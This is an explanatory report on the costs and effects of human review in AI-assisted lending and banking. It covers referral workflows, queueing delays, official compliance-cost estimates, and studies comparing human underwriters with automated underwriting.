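# Costs and Unintended Consequences of Human Oversight in AI-Assisted Lending and Banking

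## How people and models share lending and banking decisions

Banks and other lenders use automated models to score loan applicants, set interest rates and flag suspicious payments. They also have people oversee those models, often because the law requires it. In human review, a person examines a model's output on an individual case, before or after the output takes effect. Underwriting means working out whether an applicant is creditworthy and should get the loan. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for its bank examiners, adds that a sound process needs minimum requirements for information. In automated underwriting, a model approves, refuses or prices a loan and no person decides the case.

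Many banks use both people and models to make lending decisions. In 2025 the European Central Bank held workshops with 13 of the banks it supervises. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), models support a human decision in credit scoring, except on small retail loans, which are automated "sometimes" according to one slide and "often" according to another. The banks described their own practices, and the ECB had chosen them because they already used AI. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI's impact on banking* against extending the findings to the whole sector.

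### One application, from form to appeal

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. An adviser at a German bank told the researchers about a man close to retirement who had accepted a severance offer. His pension would start in ten months and the severance pay easily covered the gap, but the bank's system showed him as having no income. Suppose this man applies for a consumer loan.

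The applicant can apply online, at a branch or through an adviser. The bank combines its own records (income, expenses, account transactions) with an external credit score, which in Germany usually comes from the agency Schufa and reflects factors such as missed payments and the number of current loans. Front-desk staff can already intervene at this stage by helping applicants enter their figures correctly, since input errors are a common obstacle to getting a loan. They can also start a manual process when the form has no field for relevant facts. One banker complained that online applications lack even a free-text box. Applicants who fill in the form at home also have no staff member to notice when something such as severance pay is missing.

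The next step is to score the applicant. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, explains the traditional method. A modeller compares past accounts that went well with ones that went badly, picks the characteristics that separate them, and assigns points to each possible answer. The total is a score that ranks the applicant against others. The bank must calibrate the score against actual outcomes before it gives a reliable probability of default. The systems in the German study are simpler and apply if-then rules that follow management's instructions, while the banks in the ECB's sample mainly use models built from decision trees. In all of these systems, nobody intervenes in individual cases at this stage, and people influence the score earlier, when they choose the data and decide what counts as a bad account.

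Policy rules turn the score into an action. Lenders usually set a cut-off score and refuse applications that fall below it. Some banks add a band of scores within which a person reviews the application. The German banks show the result as a traffic light: green for approve, red for reject, and yellow for undecided. By setting these thresholds, managers intervene in every application.

A yellow light triggers a referral, which moves the case from the automated path to a risk analyst. The front desk may attach a recommendation, but it does not bind the analyst, who considers additional criteria and decides largely independently of the system. The man with the severance pay may never reach an analyst, because a file without income is likely to produce a clear red, and ordinary reds are not referred.

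A refusal brings a notice. Applicants, regulators and courts have traditionally insisted on knowing why a lender said no, as a 2026 white paper from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, recalls. The employee who explains the refusal can still intervene, because the conversation may bring the severance pay to light. After that comes the appeal. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025), by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, is a companion report for practitioners, and it describes when a red light gets a second look: either an adviser spots an exceptional case or the customer expressly asks. The EU's new consumer credit directive gives the customer a right to ask. Whenever the assessment involves automated processing, according to the European Parliament's summary, the consumer should be able to obtain human intervention from the lender. (Alerts about possible fraud or money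 laundering follow a similar path, from a model to an investigator.)

### Two kinds of credit error

A lender can go wrong in two directions, and different people pay.

| Error | What happens | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| False approval | The lender grants a loan to a borrower who then defaults | Mainly the lender, which loses principal and interest. The borrower also suffers, with debt and a damaged credit record |
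| False rejection | The lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid | Mainly the applicant, who goes without or borrows elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price. The lender forgoes the interest |

Lenders set a cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses, as the FDIC describes it. They do not try to make the two errors equally rare. If a hypothetical loan earns the lender 900 euros when the borrower repays and costs it 6,000 euros when the borrower defaults, the lender breaks even at a default probability of 900 / (900 + 6,000), or about 13%. A lender that follows this rule refuses everyone with a 15% risk, although 85 out of 100 such applicants would have repaid. Many false rejections therefore come from a cut-off that works as the lender intended. A reviewer who could tell the 85 from the 15 would be worth paying for, but whether reviewers can do that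 is an empirical question.

False approvals are also easier to detect than false refusals. A false approval shows up in the loss figures, but a refused applicant leaves no repayment record with the lender. As Züger and colleagues point out, a bank can therefore check only the loans it granted. Modellers compensate with "reject inference", a set of assumptions about how refused applicants would have performed. The FDIC considers it too expensive to lend to them just to find out. The missing records also affect any assessment of the reviewers, because a bank can count the bad loans an analyst approved but not the good customers the analyst turned away.

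### Five controls under one name

Banks use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely, for at least five separate controls that catch different errors. The ECB reports that at some of the banks in the workshops, it meant only explaining a credit decision to a customer if the customer asked.

Approval of every case requires a person to agree before any decision takes effect. In principle, this can prevent both false approvals and false rejections, but much depends on whether the person is allowed to disagree. At the German front desk, staff have effectively no discretion when the light is green or red, so their agreement adds little more than an extra step to an ordinary application.

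Reviewing only referred cases lets analysts focus on applications for which the system gives no clear answer. It costs less than having analysts approve every decision, but a case that the system classifies clearly but wrongly never reaches them. Lenders can broaden the criteria for review. The FDIC describes a matrix of two scores, in which an applicant who passes one cut-off and fails the other falls into a grey area. Some of the banks in the ECB workshops apply more human oversight to larger or riskier applications and to more complex products, whatever the score.

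Reviewers who are free to override can make a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The compliance firm Asurity, in *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, separates low-side overrides, which treat the applicant better than the algorithm would, from high-side overrides, which treat the applicant worse. The German interviews include examples of both. A credit risk expert described analysts who approve a loan despite a poor rating and analysts who refuse one despite a good rating. A financial researcher had heard a lender's representative say that the bank would turn down a consumer loan that looked fine on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling. These anecdotes don't show how often either kind of override happens or which kind turns out to be right.

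Reconsideration after a refusal can correct a false rejection, but only if the applicant knows they can ask for it. It cannot catch false approvals, because successful applicants do not appeal.

To supervise the model as a whole, someone independent of its design checks the reasoning behind it, confirms that staff use it as intended, and compares its forecasts with what borrowers later did. The FDIC suggests that its examiners check whether delinquency rises steadily as the scores indicate more risk. It also expects banks to track how overridden cases perform. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this systemic oversight and note that it often relies on data gathered over days or weeks to prevent future harm. It can reveal, for example, that a bank refuses too many people on parental leave, a pattern that someone reviewing a single file might never notice. It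 does not help an applicant the bank has already refused unless somebody reopens the file.

### What a person might know that the model does not

The usual case for human review is that people can use information that models can't. Models run on hard information, which consists of facts that a lender can record as data and check, such as income and repayment history. A person who talks to the applicant can also use soft information, which is difficult to code, such as a business owner's account of an odd month in the cash flow.

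The examples in Züger and colleagues complicate this a little. The severance pay and the pension date are facts the man could presumably document, but the system leaves them out because its form has no field for them. The same may be true of the study's case of a home loan to parents on parental leave, which went through only because an employee told the adviser to process it manually. In such cases the reviewer makes up for a gap in the form, and a better form might do the job more cheaply.

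Soft information can also mislead. The adviser who told the severance story complained about colleagues in the credit department who reject a sound business customer because the bank once had a default in the same sector. One default is weak evidence about a sector, and a model with access to the full record would probably give it little weight.

### What gives a reviewer influence

*Crediting Humans* is the closest look at these roles in consumer lending. The researchers held a roundtable with 13 experts, then 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the other nine included debt counsellors and representatives of Schufa and of the German financial supervisor, BaFin. The researchers coded the transcripts and sorted the influences on reviewers into external, personal and technical factors. They did not observe lending decisions or measure defaults. The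 study is therefore good evidence of how these experts think a reviewer's influence works, but it provides no evidence that more influence produces better loans. Züger and colleagues leave the comparison with full automation to later research.

The two main roles differ most in authority. Front-desk staff must follow the light, while analysts have wide latitude, comparable to assessing the applicant's finances afresh. The researchers do not consider more latitude better in itself, but they want banks to decide deliberately how much to give. Analysts also see more information. They receive the rating together with everything else the bank has on the applicant. According to the companion report, front-desk staff can look up the credit score, but the screen does not show it by default and they rarely check.

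The study does not include time in its list of factors, but according to the companion report, an analyst typically makes one or two decisions a day. That pace leaves room to test whether the information in a file is plausible. A bank would need a very large staff to give every small loan the same treatment.

In the interviews, some employees who work closely with the recommendation system called it AI, while managers explained that it follows fixed rules. Several experts overestimated what it could do. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the Berlin institute behind the study, warns that staff may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. Psychologists call the first failure automation bias and the second algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a model's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. The interviews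 document the misunderstanding of the system but do not measure how often it led to either failure.

Incentives affect how employees use their remaining discretion. Employees have a reason to approve loans if their bonuses depend on loan volume, and a reason to be cautious if the bank judges them on the accuracy of their forecasts. Fear of blame can make a review slower, and so more expensive, without changing the decision. Reviewers who expect serious consequences for a single wrong decision may study the file for longer yet be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation, because a mistake is easier to defend when they agreed with the system.

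Gaube and colleagues arrive at much the same conditions from research outside banking. In their framework, an overseer needs usable information, the skill to interpret it, permission and willingness to act, and an intervention within the organisation's means. They applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Because none of these is lending, the overlap with the German interviews is somewhat more persuasive.

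### Three kinds of cost

When these conditions are poor, and sometimes when they are good, human review has drawbacks. The most obvious is delay, which keeps the applicant waiting while the lender pays the reviewer's wages. Added error occurs when a reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one, and Gaube and colleagues cite research in which human oversight introduced inaccuracies and biases. Displaced risk is harder to see, because a loss moves to someone else instead of shrinking. An analyst who refuses a borderline applicant to stay out of trouble protects the bank's loss figures, but the applicant suffers a false rejection that nobody records. Blame can also move, as when a bank holds an employee responsible for decisions they had no real power to change.

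## The time and money spent on human review

When a lender sends more cases to human review, staff hours rise roughly in proportion, but if the reviewers are already busy, a small increase in cases can multiply the wait.

### The direct cost of a review

The direct cost of one review is the time it takes multiplied by the reviewer's hourly cost, plus a share of fixed expenses such as training, the software that displays the case, and records of who decided what and why.

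Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, used an hourly rate of 32 euros to estimate for the European Commission what the planned AI Act would cost businesses. At that rate, a 30-minute review costs 16 euros. For the German credit analysts who typically make one or two decisions a day, each decision would cost 120 to 240 euros, assuming a 7.5-hour working day. These sums are only illustrations, because the rate comes from the information and communication sector. Most of the experts consulted for the study thought it too low for people who work on AI.

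A 16-euro review costs less than 2% of the profit on a loan that earns the lender 900 euros, but about a third of the profit on one that earns 50. The lender also pays to review applicants it then refuses, so if it approves half of the cases it reviews, each approved loan has to cover 32 euros in review costs. The heavier burden on small loans probably helps explain why banks automate small retail loans before larger ones.

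### Why waits rise steeply near full load

The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer and one line of cases:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here λ is the average number of cases that arrive per hour, μ is the average number the reviewer could finish per hour if never idle, and W is the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review.

The formula holds under strict assumptions. Cases must arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and review times must vary at random around their average, with many short reviews and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). One reviewer must take the cases in order of arrival, and no applicant can give up. Arrivals must also stay below capacity, or the backlog grows without limit and there is no stable average.

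The formula follows from L, the average number of cases an arriving case finds ahead of it, including the one on the reviewer's desk. The new case waits for those L reviews and then its own, each taking 1/μ hours on average, so W = (L + 1)/μ. (Under the assumed spread of review times, even a half-finished case needs another 1/μ hours on average.) L also equals λW, the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case stays. Substituting λW for L and solving for W gives W = 1/(μ − λ).

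For a reviewer who can handle two cases an hour, the results are:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average total time | Time spent waiting | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 1 |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2.5 hours | 2 hours | 4 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 hours | 4.5 hours | 9 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 hours | 9.5 hours | 19 |

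When arrivals rise from 1.6 to 1.9 an hour, the workload grows by 19% but the total time quadruples, because the reviewer's spare capacity falls from 0.4 cases an hour to 0.1. The reviewer needs spare capacity to clear the backlog that forms when several cases arrive together or one file takes all morning, and can't save unused time from quiet periods for this.

This matters whenever a lender decides how many cases to refer. Suppose 16 applications arrive each hour and the lender refers 10% of them, or 1.6 cases an hour, to this reviewer. If the risk department widens the referral band to 12%, the reviewer gets 1.92 cases an hour. The hours spent on reviews rise by a fifth, but the average total time rises from 2.5 hours to 12.5. A manager who looked only at the hours spent on reviews would underestimate the effect of the change.

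Short waits also cost money, because the lender pays for some idle time. If the reviewer costs 32 euros an hour whether busy or not, each case costs 20 euros at 1.6 arrivals an hour and about 17 euros at 1.9. A lender that counts only its own spending therefore has reason to keep the reviewer busy almost all the time, which saves about 3 euros a case but makes each applicant wait 7.5 hours longer.

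The table simplifies how a real credit department works. Several reviewers who share one queue keep waits shorter than a single reviewer at the same load. Waits are also shorter when reviews vary less in length. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, the 9.5-hour wait would fall to 4.75 hours. But applications often come in surges, for example when interest rates drop, which makes waits longer. The hours in the table are working hours, so a case that takes ten hours will not be finished on the day it arrives.

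### Processing times at mortgage lenders

*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) compared US "FinTech" mortgage lenders, defined as those that let borrowers complete the whole application online, with all other mortgage lenders. In loan-level data from 2010 to 2016, FinTech lenders processed applications about 20% faster, after controlling for observable characteristics of the loans and borrowers.

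The working-paper version, Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2018), reports that FinTech lenders took about 10 fewer days than other lenders to get from application to closing. In the researchers' preferred estimates, the gap was 9.2 days for home-purchase loans and 14.6 days for refinancing, in which a borrower replaces an existing mortgage with a new one. FinTech lenders were also faster than other non-banks, so differences in bank regulation can't fully explain the gap.

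To test whether faster lenders were careless, the study examined loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which it describes as the riskiest part of the market in those years. FinTech loans defaulted about 25% less often than comparable loans from traditional lenders. According to the study, this could be due to better screening or to safer borrowers preferring to apply online.

The study can't be used to isolate how much of the 10-day difference came from human review, because it compares lenders' whole operations. FinTech lenders also collected tax returns and bank statements electronically, checked documents with software and concentrated their staff in central offices. They still employed human underwriters. Quicken Loans, through its Rocket Mortgage service, could decide on an online application in as little as eight minutes. Yet if 10 days is 20% of the average processing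 time, that average was about 50 days. Most of that time therefore had little to do with the decision itself, and a lender would not have saved 10 days just by removing its reviewers.

The study found that when the number of applications across the country doubled, processing took 13.5 days longer at traditional lenders, an increase of 26%, and 7.5 days longer at FinTech lenders. FinTech lenders' refusal rates fell relative to those of other lenders when volumes rose, so they did not keep up by turning more people away.

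This matches the direction of the effect that the queueing argument predicts, but not its size. In the one-reviewer model, if the reviewer is already busy more than half the time, doubling the arrivals would make the backlog grow forever, but real lenders hire people, pay overtime and move staff. Some lenders told the researchers that central offices made it easier to train new workers and adjust staffing, although this evidence is anecdotal.

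All of these figures are measurements, but they are old. FinTech lenders had only 8% of the market in 2016, and Fuster and colleagues already thought their difference from other lenders might be temporary, because many traditional lenders were adopting parts of the FinTech model. The 10-day gap is not a reliable estimate of the difference between automated and manual lending in 2026.

### What waiting costs the applicant

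A lender often promises a mortgage rate for a fixed number of days. If human review delays the closing beyond that period, the borrower may have to pay for an extension or accept the current rate. On a 30-year loan of $300,000, a rise from 6% to 6.25% adds about $49 to the monthly payment. Rates may also have fallen, so the expected cost of an expired offer is lower than the worst case.

Someone who is refinancing already has a home and a loan, so a delay mostly postpones the savings. If the new mortgage would cut the monthly payment by $200, the 14.6-day gap that Fuster and colleagues measured would cost the borrower just under $100, which is annoying but bearable.

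A buyer can lose much more. In the US process that Fuster and colleagues describe, a buyer first gets a pre-approval letter. The letter doesn't bind the lender, but sellers often want to see it before they consider an offer. The full checks usually start only after buyer and seller have agreed on a price, and they take anywhere from a day or two to several weeks. A seller with a second offer may not wait. The buyer then loses the house and whatever they have spent on inspections, even if the loan is later approved.

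For a small business, the timing of a loan can matter more than its price. Suppose a shop needs a loan to pay a supplier's invoice for 50,000 euros, and the supplier takes 2% off for payment within ten days. If the lender's review finishes on the twelfth day, the delay costs the shop 1,000 euros, the same as paying eight percentage points more in annual interest on a three-month loan of that size. Even if the lender made the right decision, the shop may be worse off than if it had borrowed from a slightly more expensive lender that answered quickly.

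Some applicants give up while they wait for a review. The lender then loses the profit on the loan and has already paid for part of the review. The loan in the earlier example earns 900 euros when the borrower repays. If one in every 50 reviewed applicants leaves because of the wait, and all of them would have repaid, the lender loses an average of 18 euros per reviewed case, which is more than the wage cost of a 30-minute review. The applicants who leave may also be the better risks, since they can more easily get a loan elsewhere.

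These amounts are hypothetical, but some evidence suggests that an easier process changes what borrowers do. Fuster and colleagues found more refinancing in US counties where FinTech lenders had a larger share of the market. An eight-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with an increase in the likelihood of refinancing equal to about 10% of the average, and the effect seemed strongest among borrowers who stood to gain. FinTech lenders were easier to use for reasons besides speed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of delay.

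Crowding can also raise the price of credit. Earlier research led by Fuster, which the mortgage study cites, found that both interest margins and processing times rose when lenders received more applications. Even borrowers who never missed a deadline paid higher rates because lenders lacked capacity.

### McKinsey's 70 to 75 per cent

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive of the database company MongoDB, reports that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, and tokens 20 to 25%. It attributes these often-repeated figures to the consulting firm McKinsey. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies charge for them by the million.

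The original source is McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), which makes a slightly weaker claim, that token costs "frequently" make up this share. The article is about customer service, not lending decisions. McKinsey, which advises companies on such projects, does not explain how many banks or agents the shares come from or how it measured them, so they are best treated as a consultancy's estimate.

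The shares also leave out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. And a high share doesn't necessarily mean that oversight is expensive. Suppose a bank using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spends $75 on oversight for every $25 it spends on tokens. By McKinsey's prices from early July 2026, a lightweight model cost about one twenty-fifth as much per token. If the bank switched to that model and used the same number of tokens, it would pay about $1 for them instead of $25. Oversight's share of the variable cost would rise from 75% to about 99% with no increase in reviewers' hours.

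The cost per finished task is more useful for staffing decisions. In an illustrative example from McKinsey, five to seven AI agents and two to four human oversight teams help a customer open a bank account, and the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30. McKinsey also expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of agent runs in customer onboarding. If these estimates are roughly right, review can be the largest running cost of an automated process that is still much cheaper than the old one. Cheaper tokens would then save little, so banks would do better to reduce the number of cases that need a person and simplify each review.

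### Official estimates

Governments have also tried to put a price on oversight. For the AI Act, Renda and colleagues arrived at 7,764 euros per AI system per year. They added up:

- 6,400 euros for a tenth of a data scientist's working year
- 500 euros for software
- 864 euros for 1,620 minutes of staff time at 32 euros an hour, spread over hiring, software upgrades and training

Oversight accounted for a little over a quarter of the 29,277-euro total for the five requirements priced, which also covered matters such as training data and documentation.

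The researchers checked their inputs with companies through a workshop and a questionnaire, but the inputs are still assumptions about an average AI system worth 170,000 euros. They wrote that human oversight was hard to price. They did not know how many existing systems had too little of it, what kind of oversight regulators would accept as meaningful, or whether firms would have to redesign their systems.

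The 7,764-euro estimate is a poor fit for a bank's case-by-case review because it covers a part-time specialist who monitors the system, while a credit department's costs depend on how many files it reads. A lender that sends 5,000 applications a year to a person for 30 minutes each would spend 80,000 euros on wages at the study's own hourly rate, about ten times the official figure. The estimate also leaves out delay and added error. Some respondents to the Commission's public consultation had warned about both, saying that oversight could do harm where a fast response matters and that human intervention could make accurate outputs worse.

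The same study also lists "oversight" at 62,400 euros a year, the cost of one full-time employee. That employee maintains a company's quality management system, the internal procedures that auditors inspect, and does not review individual decisions.

The totals for the whole economy depend mostly on how many systems the AI Act covers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the Commission's assessment to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses 10.9 billion euros a year by 2025. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the costs were "largely overstated", because the demanding rules would apply only to high-risk systems. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the Commission's support study, also responded to the think tank's use of its figures. In that study, the annual cost in 2025 could reach 11.4 billion euros if every AI system had to comply and no firm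 had already done any of the work. It falls to about 1.5 billion, including the cost of proving compliance, if only high-risk systems are covered and existing practices are deducted. All of these totals are projections, not records of what businesses later spent.

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated what California's proposed rules on automated decisions would cost businesses across all industries. They assumed that compliance would take a business four to six hours a day for 60 working days, at a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour, which comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. They based the hours on their own understanding of what the rules added and on what industry experts had told them about other parts of the regulatory package.

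They also did not know how many businesses the rules would affect, so they calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law and averaged the three results to get $835 million. For later years they assumed 15 to 30% of that amount. The wage in this calculation was measured, but the hours and the number of affected businesses were not.

A software developer's wage is a reasonable basis for estimating the cost of building notices and opt-out forms. It is of little use for estimating the cost of having someone hear appeals, which recurs every year and grows with the number of people who appeal. Behnke and colleagues gave one estimate for everything, with no separate amount for appeals.

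California later narrowed the rules, which cut the expected ten-year cost of the whole package from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a typical business would pay $6,058 to $65,312 at first and $20,431 a year afterwards. Those amounts include cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and the agency does not list the cost of the rules on automated decisions separately. It compares the costs with a benefit of $282 billion over ten years, but that benefit comes from fewer cybercrimes, so readers can't tell from the comparison whether reviewing a loan decision is worth the money.

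The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that, as part of the narrowing, the agency's definition of automated decision-making no longer includes uses with human involvement. A lender that has a qualified person decide each case may therefore avoid the costs of the automated-decision rules, but it still has to pay that person, so the lower official estimate does not mean that review has become cheaper.

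## Human underwriters compared with automated underwriting

The wages and delays of human review would be easier to justify if people made better lending decisions than models. Researchers can test this by having people decide some applications and a model decide others, then comparing how the loans turn out. In the best experiment of this kind, the model did better. A later study of the Covid-19 pandemic reports that people did better, but its evidence is weaker.

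### A randomised experiment at a US car lender

In 2013 a large US car lender introduced a system that could approve and price loans without an underwriter. It kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to a person or the system. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the automated loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often than those underwritten by people.

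Lenders normally automate the easy cases and refer the hard ones to human underwriters, so a simple comparison of the two groups would make the model look better than it is. Randomly assigning cases to the model or to an underwriter removes that problem.

Both percentages are relative to the human underwriters' results. According to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, the human underwriters' loans earned a 26.4% profit on the money invested, and the automated loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The automated loans' default rate was 1.6 points lower, which implies a rate of about 21.9%, compared with about 23.5% for the human underwriters' loans. These were expensive loans to risky borrowers, with an average interest rate of about 19%.

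In the online appendix to the published article, Jansen and colleagues analyse 141,023 loans, which came from about 2 million applications. Only 18,899 had reached the end of their original term when the data ended. For loans still running, they estimated future payments with a model trained on more than 15 years of earlier loans. The profit gap doesn't depend on those estimates, because it was 2.5 points among the loans whose full term had passed.

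The automated system used a fairly simple statistical model, a regression on risk factors such as credit score and income. The human underwriters followed written guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. Some of their shortfall may therefore be due to crude guidelines, and they might have done better with a finer pricing table.

The automated loans also carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. On a hypothetical five-year loan of $14,000, that adds about $3.40 a month, or roughly $200 (1.5% of the loan) over the full term. Part of the lender's extra profit therefore came from charging borrowers more. The lower default rate is better evidence that the automated system predicted risk well, since higher payments would normally make defaults more likely.

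In *Rise of the Machines*, a finance conference discussion of the study, Indarte (2021) pointed out that the data cover only loans the lender made. Without data on refused applicants, outsiders can't directly check that the human underwriters and the machine received similar applications. The lender also had to outbid competitors for each loan, so the results reflect the whole process of choosing, pricing and winning loans. Automated loans made up about 49% of the total in the appendix, so the machine did not get its higher profit per loan by lending much less.

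### Risky borrowers and the 125% limit

The machine's advantage was largest among the riskiest borrowers. Jansen and colleagues divided borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income, and calculated how many percentage points more profit the automated loans earned in each group:

| | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
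| Medium debt | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low debt | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

According to the published abstract, human and automated underwriting performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. In this table, the gap is smaller for borrowers with high scores and low debts, but automated loans still earned 2.64 points more.

The gap also grew with a loan's complexity, which the researchers defined as the expected error in predicting whether it will default. In this experiment, the human underwriters did worst on the loans that were hardest to predict. This calls into question the practice of automating clear cases and referring uncertain ones to people in the belief that people handle them better.

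Human underwriters may have lacked the ability to combine many risk factors, or they may have had other goals. For high-risk borrowers, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate on loans above 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win a loan therefore had a reason to favour risky borrowers just below that limit, where the rules still allowed a low rate. Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters' loans clustered there, with lower interest rates and borrowers who had more past bankruptcies. Automated loans earned 7.5 points more profit than human-underwritten loans just below the limit, compared with 2.3 points more for other loans close to it. The researchers found no sign that underwriters had overstated cars' values to get loans under the limit.

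According to Indarte, the lender paid underwriters an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay linked to how their loans performed. She asked whether complex loans might be easier to manipulate. If so, the poor results on complex loans would be further evidence of bad incentives, and a lender could improve those results by changing how it pays underwriters. The study does not establish how much of the gap comes from each cause.

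### What loan officers do with the file

Indarte also wondered whether algorithms would do worse where soft information matters more, such as in small-business lending. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, had studied a lender of that kind, using more than 30,000 loans made in China between 2011 and 2015. The lender used no scoring algorithm and assigned borrowers to loan officers at random. Because every borrower paid nearly the same interest rate, the officers' main choice after approval was how much to lend.

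The officers could see 70 pieces of hard information about each borrower, or 205 variables if each category of answer is counted separately. Liu trained one model to predict repayment and another to imitate each officer's decisions. In the first model, 147 variables helped predict repayment. The officers used only 25 to 56 and mostly weighed each one separately, so they missed combinations, such as a type of education that matters more in one industry than in another.

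The officers also overreacted to conspicuous bad figures. Liu counted a figure, such as a large drop in cash flow, as conspicuous if it fell in the worst 5% for all borrowers. These figures are real warning signs, since 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted had at least one, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. But the officers gave borrowers with such figures smaller loans than their overall risk justified.

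To estimate what these mistakes cost, Liu reassigned the loan amounts the officers had approved each month, giving the larger ones to borrowers with lower predicted risk but never giving anyone more than they had requested. On loans not used to train the model, this would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%. Unlike the US result, this is a simulation. The lender never made the reassigned loans, so Liu had to estimate how borrowers would have repaid a different amount.

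The officers could also see photographs of the business and phone the borrower, relatives or co-workers. Liu measured this soft information as the part of each officer's decision that the hard information did not explain, and found that it strongly predicted repayment. Pure guesswork would not predict repayment, but some of the unexplained part may be hard information that the model imitating the officers missed.

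Figures that stood out also prompted loan officers to gather more soft information. An officer who sees a sudden drop in cash flow may lend too little because of it, but is also more likely to call the borrower and ask what happened.

### The pandemic as a test

Both lenders' models worked in fairly stable conditions. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied what happens when conditions change suddenly. US rules require companies that sell securities backed by car loans to report on each loan, including whether a person or an automated system approved it. Khoei used these reports to compare new-car loans made before and after Covid-19 arrived.

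The lenders did not randomly assign applications to human or automated underwriting, so the study uses credit scores at which the share of automated loans jumps but borrowers barely differ. At Nissan's finance company, the share jumps by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. A borrower with a score of 719 is much like one with 721 but is more likely to get a human underwriter. At Volkswagen's finance company, the share jumps by 20 percentage points at 660 and by 24 at 700. If defaults also change abruptly at these cut-offs, the difference in underwriting method may be the cause.

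Most borrowers near a cut-off would get the same method on either side of it. To estimate the effect on those whose method does change, the analysis uses a ratio:

effect of automation = jump in the default rate / jump in the share of automated loans

Khoei applied a fuzzy regression discontinuity to 179,968 loans within 20 points of the cut-offs and compared the results before and after the pandemic began.

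Among loans near these cut-offs, she found no significant difference in defaults between the two methods before the pandemic. This fits the US experiment reasonably well, because her borrowers had fairly good credit, with an average score of 722. After the pandemic began, automated loans near the cut-offs were 9.1 percentage points more likely than human-approved ones to default within 24 months and 14.3 points more likely within 36.

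### Does the comparison isolate human judgment?

The estimate of 14.3 points is suspiciously large. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months, and about a third of the loans were automated. If automation had added 14.3 points to the default rate of every automated loan, that alone would have raised the average to almost 5%. The estimate applies only to borrowers whose method changes at a cut-off, so it needn't match the average. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 to 26 points.

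The division explains much of this. In the regressions behind the result, crossing a cut-off raised the share of automated loans by only about 5.6 percentage points after the pandemic began. The difference between defaults above and below the cut-offs changed by roughly 0.8 points, and dividing that by 0.056, which multiplies it by about 18, gives the 14.3 points. Any other small influence on this difference would be multiplied by the same amount.

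A general fall in defaults could have that effect. Before the pandemic, 4.8% of borrowers below the cut-offs defaulted within 36 months, compared with 3.5% of those above. The average for the whole period was 2.7%, lower than either figure, so defaults must have fallen among later loans. Government support might explain the fall.

If defaults halved on both sides of the cut-offs for reasons unrelated to underwriting, the difference between the two groups would shrink from 1.3 points to 0.65. Khoei's method would count this as a relative worsening of 0.65 points above the cut-offs, where more loans are automated. Dividing by 0.056 turns that into almost 12 points. Her regressions adjust for credit score but assume that the link between score and default stayed the same throughout. Much of the measured effect could therefore appear even if the automated systems worked as well as before.

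Differences in loan terms also complicate the comparison. After the pandemic began, automated loans near the cut-offs were larger relative to the car's value than human-approved ones. Khoei thinks this is because human underwriters had become more cautious, which would be an effect of judgment. But interest rates on automated loans also rose relative to those on human-approved loans, which she attributes to lenders charging more for the risk that their models were wrong. She accepts that the higher rates may explain part of the rise in defaults. Defaults caused by rates that company policy set would be little evidence of underwriters' skill.

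The study also measures defaults, not profit. It covers only loans that lenders made, so it would miss any additional creditworthy applicants whom more cautious underwriters rejected.

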